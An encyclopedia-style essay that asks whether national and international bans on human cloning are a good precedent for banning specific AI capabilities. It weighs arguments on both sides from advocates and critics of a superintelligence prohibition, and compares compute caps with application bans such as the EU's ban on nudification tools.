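# Human cloning bans as a precedent for restricting specific AI capabilities

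## What the cloning bans forbid and what similar AI bans would forbid

Human cloning bans are laws that forbid making a child who carries nearly the same nuclear genes as another person, living or dead. A few countries had such laws by the early 1990s, and dozens more adopted them after February 1997, when news broke that scientists in Scotland had produced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. No one has ever verified the birth of a human clone. People who want to restrict dangerous AI capabilities cite this record as evidence that societies can reject a powerful technology. Doubters answer that cloning was unusually easy to reject. Judging between them requires knowing what the cloning laws forbid and what a comparable AI law would forbid, and AI proposals differ greatly in what they would forbid.

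### Nuclear transfer and the two kinds of cloning

Scientists cloned Dolly by nuclear transfer. An ordinary body cell has two sets of chromosomes in its nucleus. An egg has one set, and a sperm normally supplies the other. In nuclear transfer, a scientist replaces the egg's nucleus with one from a body cell, which already has both sets, so no sperm is needed.

Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, describes how researchers cloned Dolly the sheep. They removed the nucleus from one sheep's egg, fused the egg with a cell from another sheep, and gave it a jolt of electricity. The second sheep had been dead for several years, but a laboratory had kept its cells growing. The egg began to divide as though fertilized, and the researchers placed the embryo in a ewe's uterus, where it grew into a healthy lamb. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, according to Abel (1998), in *1997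 California Legislative Service 688 (West)*, a commentary on California's cloning law.

Dolly's genes came almost entirely from the dead sheep, except for a little DNA that the egg kept outside its nucleus. A human clone would likewise be a twin born years later, not an exact duplicate. UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008) states that differences in development, surroundings and the chemical marks on DNA rule out an identical human being.

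Reproductive cloning and research cloning (often called therapeutic cloning) involve the same steps until the point when an embryo would be placed in a uterus. Reproductive cloning continues to pregnancy and birth. In research cloning, scientists keep the cloned embryo alive in the laboratory for five or six days and then take stem cells from it. Those cells can in principle become any tissue, and a patient who supplied the nucleus should be able to receive the tissue without an immune reaction. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon first derived stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013. Mitalipov did not try to start a pregnancy with one, and as far as Greely could tell, no one else has either.

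In a country that permits research cloning, a single step separates the lawful act from the crime. People disagree about whether that step makes a moral difference. Langlois (2017) explains in *The global governance of human cloning* that people who believe human life begins at fertilization regard research cloning as reproductive too, because they believe a new human life already exists in the dish. This disagreement recurs in nearly all the lawmaking that followed.

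### How the bans spread

Some bans are older than Dolly. *Variations and voids*, a 2004 survey of the law in thirty countries, lists a 1992 Austrian act that implicitly prohibits both kinds of cloning. After Dolly was announced, governments rushed to ban human cloning or, according to Greely, to say that they had already banned it. In November 1997, UNESCO's member states adopted a declaration that called reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity, and the World Health Organization passed resolutions against it in 1997 and 1998. The declaration is not binding, and the 1998 resolution only urged states to legislate.

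The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, went further in 1998 with a protocol that binds the states that ratify it. Nineteen of the Council's 40 members signed on January 12, less than a week after the Chicago physicist Richard Seed announced plans for a human cloning clinic. Abel reports that Britain refused to sign because its government thought the text too strict, while the German government refused because it thought the text not strict enough. By 2017, 23 of the Council's 47 members had ratified the protocol, according to Langlois.

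The United States never passed a federal ban on human cloning. In 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to outlaw creating cloned human embryos for any purpose, and it passed the bill again in 2003, but the Senate did not act on it. Other members of Congress wanted to ban reproductive cloning but allow cloning for research, and neither side could get its bill enacted. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, which covers this history, counts seven states that ban both research and reproductive cloning and ten that ban only reproductive cloning. More than half the states had no cloning law.

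Much the same disagreement defeated the attempt at a world treaty. In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to take up a binding convention against reproductive cloning. Some governments feared that a treaty banning only reproductive cloning would tacitly approve research cloning, and governments that wanted the research could not accept a ban on both. In November 2003, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, delegates voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to adjourn the debate without acting on any proposal.

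The UN General Assembly eventually adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning on March 8, 2005, with 84 votes in favor, 34 against and 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005). The Declaration is not binding. It asks states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human ..." and with protecting human life. Governments can read this as either allowing or banning research cloning, depending on whether they think it violates human dignity. Voting against the Declaration did not mean supporting the cloning of babies. Britain, for example, opposed the text because it did not explicitly allow embryo cloning for research, as the Progress Educational Trust reported at the time in *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

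Estimates of how many countries forbid reproductive cloning vary. The most useful figure comes from a 2007 United Nations University study, whose co-author said that more than 50 countries had legislated bans, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, gives about 46 in its *Human Cloning Policies* and "some five dozen" in its *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning*. The counts differ partly because authors define a ban differently. UNESCO's table of national laws leaves out countries that rely on guidelines, for example, and in 2004 China had ministerial regulations against reproductive cloning but no statute. By these counts, between a little under a quarter and a little under a third of the world's states have bans, though these include most of the rich states with large research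 establishments, with the obvious exception of the United States.

The best-known claim to have cloned a human came from Clonaid, a company founded by a religious group called the Raëlians. In December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve, and by 2004 it was claiming 14 cloned children. Clonaid allowed no independent tests, and few people believed it.

### Application bans and capability bans

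AI laws differ in somewhat the same way as the two kinds of cloning ban. An *application ban* forbids a particular use of AI, while a *capability ban* forbids building or holding an AI system that can do a certain thing, however it is used.

The European Union has a new application ban on nudification tools, which are AI systems that make sexual or naked images of a real person without consent. The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, under which no one may market, put into service or use a system that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A companion clause covers child sexual abuse material.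 A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban applies to sellers as well as users. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists systems designed to produce this kind of output among those the ban covers. The objection is only to this kind of output, so companies may keep improving image generators for everything else.

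The clearest example of a capability ban is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in the US Congress on September 23, 2026. It would forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy superintelligence. The word usually means AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks, but the bill defines it more broadly to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An AI that only equaled people at a broad range of tasks would therefore be illegal, even if its builder wanted it only for curing diseases. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that penalties would reach up to 20 years in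 prison in some cases and that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Arguments over such proposals often refer to general-purpose models, which are AI models that can do many different kinds of task, including tasks their developers never specifically planned for. The same model may draft a contract, find a bug in a program and explain a chemical reaction. Its abilities come from one training process and are not separate components that an engineer could simply leave out.

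Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Lawmakers like it as a proxy for capability because a developer can work it out before training begins, whereas capabilities can be measured only by testing the finished model. Congress Docket, a website that summarizes American bills, describes a Senate bill that would class an AI system as "advanced" if its training took more than 10^26 operations. A single chip performing a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips would need about four months, so exceeding the threshold takes a large and expensive installation.

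An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can download, copy and run the model. Neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies.

Under these definitions, a law that forbids only reproductive cloning looks like an application ban, because nuclear transfer with human cells stays legal and only one use of it is a crime. A law that forbids making cloned human embryos for any purpose is nearer to a capability ban, but only roughly, since scientists can still perfect the technique on sheep and monkeys. Governments at the UN could not agree on this broader prohibition. UNESCO's working group thought countries could still agree on a ban on reproductive cloning alone. The narrower ban therefore has wider support, which complicates the use of cloning as a precedent for a capability ban.

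### What an argument from precedent has to establish

The cloning bans are evidence about what happens when governments forbid a technology. They don't bind AI legislators the way a court precedent can bind a later judge. To base a forecast about AI on this evidence, a person has to show that the bans worked, explain why they worked, and show that the same causes are present for AI.

The bans worked only if someone would have made a cloned child without them, and the absence of clones does not establish that. Many countries never banned reproductive cloning, as Greely points out, and no one is known to have produced a clone in those countries either. Oregon, where Mitalipov's team cloned its human embryos, had no law restricting human cloning, according to The New Atlantis. Bans in some countries may have influenced scientists in all of them. But the danger to mother and child may have deterred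 everyone, or hardly anyone may have wanted a clone. In either case, the laws forbade something that was not going to happen anyway.

Suppose the bans did make the difference. The explanation that skeptics of the precedent usually give for their success rests on four conditions:

- Low demand. Few people wanted a cloned child.
- A narrow and identifiable forbidden act. Either someone puts a cloned embryo into a uterus or no one does.
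- A small number of enforcement points. An enforcement point is a place, firm or material that the forbidden activity must pass through and that the authorities can inspect or block. A would-be cloner needs human eggs, a laboratory and a clinic, and under California's law of 1997 a clinic that took part would lose its business license.
- Near-universal revulsion. Most people found the idea repellent, although Langlois notes that cloning did have defenders, who appealed to reproductive freedom or hoped for a new treatment for infertility.

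If revulsion alone was enough to sustain the cloning bans, a ban might hold even against something profitable, as long as people loathed it. But if the bans held because demand for cloning was low, revulsion would not sustain a ban on something that companies and governments badly want.

Cloning has to be compared with each AI capability separately, because a nudification tool and a superintelligence have very little in common as things to forbid. If a condition that helped the cloning bans succeed is missing for an AI capability, their success is no reason to expect a ban on that capability to succeed. Such a ban might still work, because something else might have the same effect as the missing condition.

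A more modest use of the precedent is to rebut the claim that no society ever gives up a technology it is able to build. That takes only one real case of refusal, whether or not AI resembles cloning. But it must be a case where people held back, not one where they never cared to try.

Disagreement over these steps leads to four positions. Some advocates of restricting AI argue that governments saw a powerful technology coming and refused it, and could refuse dangerous AI capabilities too. Their critics reply that cloning was easy to ban because it met all four conditions, and that advanced AI meets few or none of them. Others accept the precedent for application bans on narrow, widely hated uses, such as nudification, but not for capability bans. Still others think lawmakers should not copy the cloning bans at all, because legislatures drafted them hastily and often so broadly that they threatened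 ordinary medical research.

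## The case that cloning bans show AI development can be refused

Max Tegmark is the best-known person to argue that humanity refused cloning and can also refuse superintelligence. He is an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building smarter-than-human AI. In October 2025, a radio host asked him whether regulating such AI was still possible. Tegmark offered cloning as a counterexample to the view that companies will always build a profitable technology. He said that a person who could make a million copies of the host, with improved DNA, would earn a fortune, but scientists and the public found the idea disgusting, it became stigmatized, and governments eventually banned it. "We've stopped a lot of very profitable tech before. We can do it again," he concluded in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*.

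Those two sentences make separate claims. The weaker claim is that people do not inevitably build every technology that promises money and power, and the stronger is that a ban on dangerous AI would hold. Cloning supports the weaker claim fairly well but the stronger one much less, and the advocates who defend the stronger claim in detail rely mostly on other evidence.

### Tegmark's argument

Tegmark had already compared AI with cloning at a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2024. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he asked the audience to imagine someone claiming that society would lose its vaccines unless all biotechnology, including human cloning, stayed completely unregulated. He said no one would believe this, because drug companies meet legal safety standards and still invent medicines. He thinks AI could work the same way. Governments would forbid artificial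 general intelligence (AGI), by which he means smarter-than-human AI that can do virtually any task, and companies would keep building "tool AI" for specific problems such as curing diseases.

On this view, refusing a technology means giving up very little. Biotechnology companies gave up almost nothing when governments banned cloning babies, since making vaccines, for example, doesn't require cloned embryos. How much AI companies would give up depends on whether they can build AI tools without also building what Tegmark wants to forbid. A company that improves a general-purpose model for medical research may also be getting closer to AGI, even if it doesn't intend to.

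Tegmark also argues that governments have no reason to cheat. He calls the competition to build AGI a "suicide race", because any government that won it would lose its power to the machine, and he thinks this is as true for China as for the United States. He wants both countries to adopt binding safety standards at home and then press the rest of the world to follow. If he is right, a ban on AGI would need less policing than a ban that countries would gain by breaking. But this depends on governments agreeing with him, because one that expects to control its AGI has a strong reason to build it.

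A week before the radio interview, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The institute's definition is narrower than the one in the Sanders-Casar bill. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text of the statement, under which the prohibition would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

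The proposal's two conditions make it different from most government statements on cloning. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. UNESCO's declaration objected to cloning on grounds of human dignity, an objection that no improvement in safety would remove.

### When people refused cloning, and why

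Tegmark told The World that the decisive discussion took place in the 1970s. People speculated about human cloning then, but most of the laws came only after Dolly, as did President Clinton's moratorium on federal funding for human cloning research, which the media scholar Dave Karpf recounts. Tegmark may have been thinking of another 1970s episode, in which biologists who had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another paused some of their own experiments, then worked under guidelines after a conference at Asilomar in California. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists that pause separately from cloning.

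European governments signed a protocol against human cloning eleven months after the news of Dolly. That speed matters because Tegmark wants governments to act soon. If refusing cloning had taken two decades of discussion, campaigners against superintelligence would have little hope of repeating it in time. But European governments were reacting to a live cloned sheep, while Tegmark is asking governments to act before anyone has built superintelligence.

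He is also inconsistent about the cause. In the radio interview, he said stigma led to a ban. Talking to the broadcaster Glenn Beck, he credited stigma alone, saying cloning became "so stigmatized it just didn't happen", according to Blaze Media's *MIT professor’s 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* (2025). The second version fits the United States better, since Congress never passed a ban. If stigma is what stopped cloning, campaigners should try to stigmatize superintelligence, because a law against it might achieve little until AI researchers were ashamed to work on it. Greg Colbourn, another advocate of halting AI, also argues for a taboo.

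### The people who said cloning was inevitable

Tegmark told Beck that AI companies' lobbyists use the idea of inevitability as a psychological trick. Karpf has looked at what happened the last time people made such claims. Between 1997 and 2002 the technology magazine WIRED repeatedly told its readers that human cloning was coming and that they should get used to it. In June 1997 Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in the magazine that fear of clones was a form of racism. The March 1998 cover showed a blond child who was supposedly a clone born in 1999, and advertised a short story about biologists who secretly defy Clinton's moratorium. In an essay in the same issue, Richard Seed, the physicist who planned a cloning clinic, wrote that if he didn't clone a human, someone else would.

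In February 2001 a magazine ran a cover story by Brian Alexander with the claim that someone would clone a human within the next 12 months. Alexander had found a scientist who thought he had worked out the procedure and a rich, grieving father who wanted his son back. Michael Bishop, president of the cloning company Infigen, told Alexander that someone had probably cloned a human already, because it was "too bloody easy".

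Karpf thinks these predictions failed because the people who made them misunderstood how science works, picturing a lone genius who breaks the rules. But the university biologists in the short story would have had to lie to the board that reviews research on human subjects and falsify their annual reports. The university would have fired the whole team, tenured or not, and no one would have hired its junior members again. They would have risked this for a procedure that rarely worked, even in sheep.

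A scientist who left the university would still have needed equipment, years of funding, and other researchers to find mistakes before achieving a breakthrough. Karpf, drawing on the economist Mariana Mazzucato, adds that private investors seldom pay for science at such an early stage. They will back a hundred companies and expect three to succeed, but they stay away when nobody can estimate the odds. Basic research therefore depends heavily on public money, which governments withheld from human cloning.

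Karpf's history is good evidence for the weak claim. People with some expertise made specific predictions, one with a deadline, and they were wrong. The history also shows that a few people wanted clones and looked for ways to get them, so indifference alone can't explain why the predictions failed. The claim that cloning will happen eventually can't be proved wrong, because it has no date, and it gives a legislature no reason to do nothing now. Karpf makes the same complaint about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that AGI is nearly certain and that another company will build it if OpenAI doesn't. In Karpf's view, people like Altman use talk of inevitability to avoid explaining why anyone should want AGI.

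Karpf's explanation does not apply to AI companies, which is a problem for the strong claim. The would-be cloners lacked laboratories, funding and colleagues, while the companies developing advanced AI have all three and mostly aren't breaking any rules.

Karpf's material also gives reason to doubt Tegmark's claim that cloning would have earned a fortune. Alexander, who believed clones were coming, wrote that the market for them "doesn't quite exist yet". Infigen apparently made most of its money by suing other companies over patents, and it shut down in 2003 after losing a dispute. Tegmark's million improved copies would have required genetic enhancement as well as cloning, and he did not say who would have paid for them.

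### Other technologies that people have held back

If cloning is a doubtful example of a profitable technology, advocates can point to others. Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues that restraint is ordinary. She lists technologies that people have pursued much more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and large parts of medical research. She guesses that all of them have substantial economic value. Her list also includes human cloning, but she doesn't explain what held it back.

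Grace also thinks that economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, and no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. She denies that holding back requires a world government, since people often coordinate simply because each of them expects disapproval. For example, people don't wear Victorian clothes to work, though no treaty forbids it. Coordination of this kind is a fair description of what happened with cloning, where scientists in many countries abstained even though the UN never agreed on a binding convention.

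The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected more cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), though cloning is not among them. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. Soviet officials canceled an early version of the internet. The physicist Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built.

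Maas warns that people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones they didn't. When people do remember an abandoned technology, they tend to assume it would never have worked. Those who dismiss the cloning bans as unnecessary could be making this mistake. But Maas also found that many decisions to abandon a technology had little to do with caution. Cost, bureaucratic infighting and conflicts of interest ended several projects, and only in a few cases did officials seem to have acted on genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. A list of abandoned technologies therefore greatly overstates how often governments refused one out of such concern. Maas is also guarded about AI. Restraint was easier in the past when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, when one institution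 controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are weaker or missing for AI.

AI Impacts has examined a few cases in more depth, though again not cloning. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied geoengineering, nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Rick Korzekwa (2023) summarizes the results in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*. Far more money was at stake in these cases than in cloning. Geoengineering to cool the planet might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, yet climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research. Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce those norms.

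His serious reservation, however, is that it is unclear whether anyone in a position to act could have collected that money. Much of the benefit of nuclear power, for example, would have gone to the general public as cleaner air. A company gives up little by forgoing a technology it wouldn't profit from. Korzekwa expects AI companies to capture more of the value they create. He also points out that the norm against geoengineering worked by keeping scientists away from a young field, whereas many people have already built careers in AI. Such norms can also weaken quickly. After one prominent climate scientist published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

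### Whether stopping AI would take a police state

Heninger has also replied to people who think that only a worldwide police state could keep AI from advancing. They expect researchers to move to countries with looser rules, and they expect better algorithms to let someone build AGI on a personal computer one day. In 2023, Heninger answered them with the history of nuclear power in the United States, where regulators kept adding requirements until new plants no longer made economic sense, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone told in 1978 that the country would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might instead have predicted a war, an economic collapse or a dictatorship. Heninger admits that these dates are slightly unfair, since they run from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another.

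The nuclear industry did not flourish abroad either. Countries that still build reactors mostly use types that engineers developed before 1970. Heninger attributes this to the fact that most of an industry's innovation happens in one or a few cities, and these clusters are so hard to create that when regulation destroys one, another country seldom replaces it. Copying a finished technology is much easier, so he thinks governments have a better chance of preventing an invention than of stopping its spread afterward. He mentions cloning only in passing, noting that no army has cloned its best soldiers.

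Heninger gives three reasons why AI might be different, and answers each of them:

- Researchers can work on AI remotely more easily than on other new technologies. Heninger replies that governments can apply the law both where the work happens and where the researchers live, and that the United States takes a broad view of where its law applies.
- Anyone can send a finished AI system across a border as software. But most proposals regulate the hardware needed for training, he says, so they take effect before there is anything to send.
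- Powerful AI would give a large economic advantage to whoever adopts it. Heninger answers that policymakers don't know this. They only know that people are telling them so, and promises about AI sound much like the hype about other technologies.

The second reply works only if governments act in time, because they cannot use hardware controls to recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The third reply has weakened the most, because by 2025 companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI and policymakers could see that customers were paying for it.

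In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, Tegmark (2023) told US senators that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor led to a near-complete shutdown of the nuclear industry, which deprived the country of an abundant source of clean energy. He urged them to regulate AI early to prevent a similar outcome. Nuclear power shows that a halt can last for decades even when the technology is valuable, but it is an awkward model for the kind of ban he wants because regulation and public opposition held back the whole industry, including good reactors. The cloning bans left most of biotechnology alone, but the practice they banned had never earned anyone much money. Neither case shows a government removing one very valuable capability from an industry while the rest of that industry thrives.

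Heninger says the successful bans took a concerted effort. Most of his examples have lasted about 50 years, and he thinks they offer some evidence about a century-long pause but very little about a permanent one.

### Aguirre's limits on computing power

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), who runs the Future of Life Institute, where Tegmark is president, describes in more detail how a ban might work. He writes that humanity has already limited several technologies, including weapons of mass destruction, eugenics and the bioengineering of humans. He wants governments to limit superintelligence too, by capping the computation used for AI. No one could put more than 10^27 operations into a model, including its training, or run one at more than 10^20 operations per second. Developers would have to report any model above a hundredth of either limit.

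Aguirre considers this enforceable because advanced AI needs specialized chips that very few companies can make. One firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them. The chips could also contain locks like those that disable stolen phones, so that a large cluster would stop working unless a licensing body kept renewing its permission.

Aguirre acknowledges that computation is only a rough proxy for capability and that developers keep learning to do more with less. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general-purpose models improved at that rate, then after five years a developer could match a 10^27-operation model with about a hundredth of the computation (2.5^5 is roughly 98). The cap would have to fall just as fast to keep forbidding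 the same capabilities. As it fell, and as chips became cheaper, it would apply to more ordinary computing.

Developers can also pass a limit before anyone enacts it. An earlier version of Aguirre's plan used 10^26 operations as its example limit. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first model to exceed that figure, in February 2025, and it projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Cloning laws have not needed this kind of updating, because putting a cloned embryo into a uterus is the same act now as in 1997.

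A ban on superintelligence would also need more international cooperation than cloning bans have had. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre (2025) reasons that developers can usually get around one country's ban by moving to another, so he wants an international agreement, with verification, that includes at least the United States and China. Countries never agreed on a cloning treaty, yet no one is known to have produced a human clone. This gives some support to the hope that norms and scattered national laws will be enough, but it is no evidence that rival governments would sign and obey the kind of treaty Aguirre believes AI requires.

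Aguirre concedes something similar in a footnote. He offers cloned supersoldiers as a precedent, since armies have never created them even though the technology is probably within reach. But he writes that armies chose not to create them, not that anyone stopped them. He adds that the record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great". By his account, then, a ban on superintelligence depends on first persuading the United States and China that they do not want it.

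## The case that AI lacks what made cloning easy to ban

In 2023 Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on AGI, and Matthew Barnett disagreed online about whether AI could become as taboo as human cloning. Critics of the cloning precedent still use most of Barnett's objections. Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy, had written an essay against pausing AI indefinitely. He argued that keeping up a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, because training powerful AI would eventually become cheap enough for people all over the world to do it.

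Colbourn replied that nobody would need a police state if the world accepted that AGI would by default cause human extinction, because a strong enough taboo would emerge. He asked how many human clones had been born in today's world, which is not a police state. Barnett granted that a taboo might hold back AI for many decades, but he thought this unlikely.

### Moratoria that end and moratoria that last

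Barnett had already used cloning in his essay as an example of a ban that may never end. He divided moratoria on technology into those that soon ended and those that governments later turned into lasting law. The first group included the voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research in 1974, the US drug regulator's partial moratorium on genetic screening in 2013, and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The second included the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground, which became a treaty in 1963, and the moratoria on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit.

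He expected an AI moratorium to last. Governments would want proof of safety before lifting it, and no one knows how to prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions. After a long pause, developers would also have far more computing power than they had used before it, so AI might advance suddenly. Governments that foresaw this might keep extending the pause. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every plant.

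Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. So he thought a ban was possible, but he doubted that it could rest mainly on a taboo, as the cloning bans may have, and he feared what governments would do to maintain a ban without a taboo.

His two lists don't explain why some moratoria last, but part of the reason is probably the conditions for lifting them. Precautions were enough to end the DNA pause, but they could not resolve the objection that cloning violates human dignity. The Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition on superintelligence is closer to the DNA pause because it includes conditions for lifting it, but if developers can never meet them, it would last as long as the cloning bans.

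### Barnett's seven reasons

Most of Barnett's reasons for doubting a taboo match the four conditions that made cloning easy to ban. He also added two more conditions, that no firms had invested heavily in cloning people and that nobody who made one clone could cheaply make thousands more.

| Barnett's reason | Condition it concerns | Did Colbourn reply? | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded companies are already pursuing AGI | Firms already invested (added) | Yes | Much stronger |
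| Training AGI may one day cost less than cloning one person | Few enforcement points | No | Weaker so far |
| Anyone can copy a trained model | Cheap copying (added) | No | Stronger |
| The payoff is larger and comes sooner | Low demand | No | Stronger |
| The hardware has innocent uses | Narrow act, few enforcement points | Yes | Stronger |
| Software does not disgust people | Near-universal revulsion | Yes | Weaker |
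| People are unlikely to agree on the danger | Near-universal revulsion | Yes, mostly conceding it | Somewhat weaker |

Barnett did not think well-funded companies had ever tried hard to clone people, though he said he could be wrong. He seems to have been right. The attempts described in STAT's *Cloning humans is technically possible. It's curious no one has tried* (2020) came from the fringe. Clonaid ran a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped it, and then moved to the Bahamas. Two other would-be cloners said they had started pregnancies but never announced a birth. Infigen, the cloning company in Karpf's history, worked with animals.

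Apart from demand, investment also makes a ban harder because it creates people who would lose something they already have. Hardly anyone lost a job or a fortune when governments banned cloning, but a ban on AGI would hurt companies, employees and shareholders who can afford to fight it. In the transcript of The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark says that AI lobbyists in Washington now outnumber those of the drug and fossil fuel industries combined. This objection is far stronger than it was in 2023 because companies have invested much more in AI since then.

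Colbourn replied that eugenics had been popular in polite society until the Nazis came along. Eugenics is a better precedent than cloning in this respect, because it became taboo despite having respectable supporters. But it took mass murder to discredit it, and Colbourn said later in the exchange that he hoped AI would not need a catastrophe first.

### Cheap training and cheap copies

Barnett's impression was that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, but he thought training an AGI might eventually cost about $1 million. He based the second figure on an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, from which he inferred that about 10^24 operations might be enough to train a human-level AI. That much computation cost roughly $1 million at 2023 prices.

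So far, leading AI models have cost more than Barnett's hypothetical clone. The largest passed 10^26 operations in 2025, a hundred times his figure. That would cost about $100 million at the price he used, which only a few organizations can pay. But Barnett was talking about the eventual cost, and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling.

The ease of copying AI models is the more serious problem for the precedent. Each additional human clone would need another egg, pregnancy and childhood, while copying an AI model takes only storage, and running the copy takes only chips. Barnett concluded that one rich person might have to succeed in building the model only once.

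If someone had secretly cloned a child in 2002, the bans would have failed in that case but could have kept working everywhere else. If someone secretly trained an AGI and released it, that one violation might end the ban. The cloning record therefore can't show that an AI ban would hold well enough, because the cloning bans didn't need to be perfect. Colbourn did not answer this point, and developers have since published increasingly capable open-weight models. He could have replied that large models still need a lot of hardware to run, so a limit on running them, like Aguirre's, might work.

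### How soon the technology pays

Barnett also thought that AGI would pay off much more than cloning, and much sooner. He and his Mechanize co-founders returned to this point two years later in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies whatever anyone chooses, but admit that cloning looks like "a genuine counterexample". They think, however, that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage, and only about one human generation has passed since it became feasible. A country that had started cloning its best physicists in 2000 would have gained little so far, because the oldest clones would only be about the age of graduate students.

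Barnett and colleagues also discount nuclear power, because countries that gave it up could burn coal or gas instead. They consider nuclear weapons the real test, since nothing else could replace them and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. They also point to failed attempts to restrict other technologies. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

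Encryption is the most worrying of these examples for anyone who wants to ban an AI capability, because it is software, like AI. Nuclear weapons are weaker evidence than Barnett and colleagues suppose, because Maas's count of abandoned programs shows that many countries gave up on these weapons even though they had no substitute.

Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, thinks the argument is circular. In *Technocalvinism*, he points out that Barnett and his co-founders begin by saying that inventions appear almost spontaneously once they are possible, but then limit the claim to technologies with an overwhelming advantage. This lets them dismiss any technology that people refused as one that didn't matter enough. Drago quotes the passage at length but leaves out the lines about cloning, where his opponents come closest to conceding his point.

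The charge of circularity is fair to their general theory but less fair to their claims about cloning. Anyone could have worked out in 1997 that a clone would need about 20 years to grow up, without waiting to see whether people would refuse the technology.

Colbourn didn't reply directly to the point about payoff, but his starting assumption implies an answer. Barnett specified that the payoff came from *aligned* AGI, AGI that does what people want. If nobody can align it, nobody gets the payoff, and Colbourn believes that extinction is the default outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) compares what countries would gain from racing to superintelligence with what they would gain from a mutual moratorium, depending on factors such as the size of the winner's advantage. It argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. Like Tegmark's argument about a "suicide race", this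 can persuade only governments that already believe in the danger.

### What else a ban would catch

The chips that train AI also run video games, and Barnett thought a taboo strong enough to stop AGI would have to cover many things people now consider harmless. Colbourn answered that governments would only need to ban huge concentrations of chips, at least initially. Like Aguirre's cap, the limit would have to fall as algorithms improved, but by then governments would probably have halted progress in hardware too. Ordinary users wouldn't notice for a long time, and could gradually get used to a smaller allowance of computing power.

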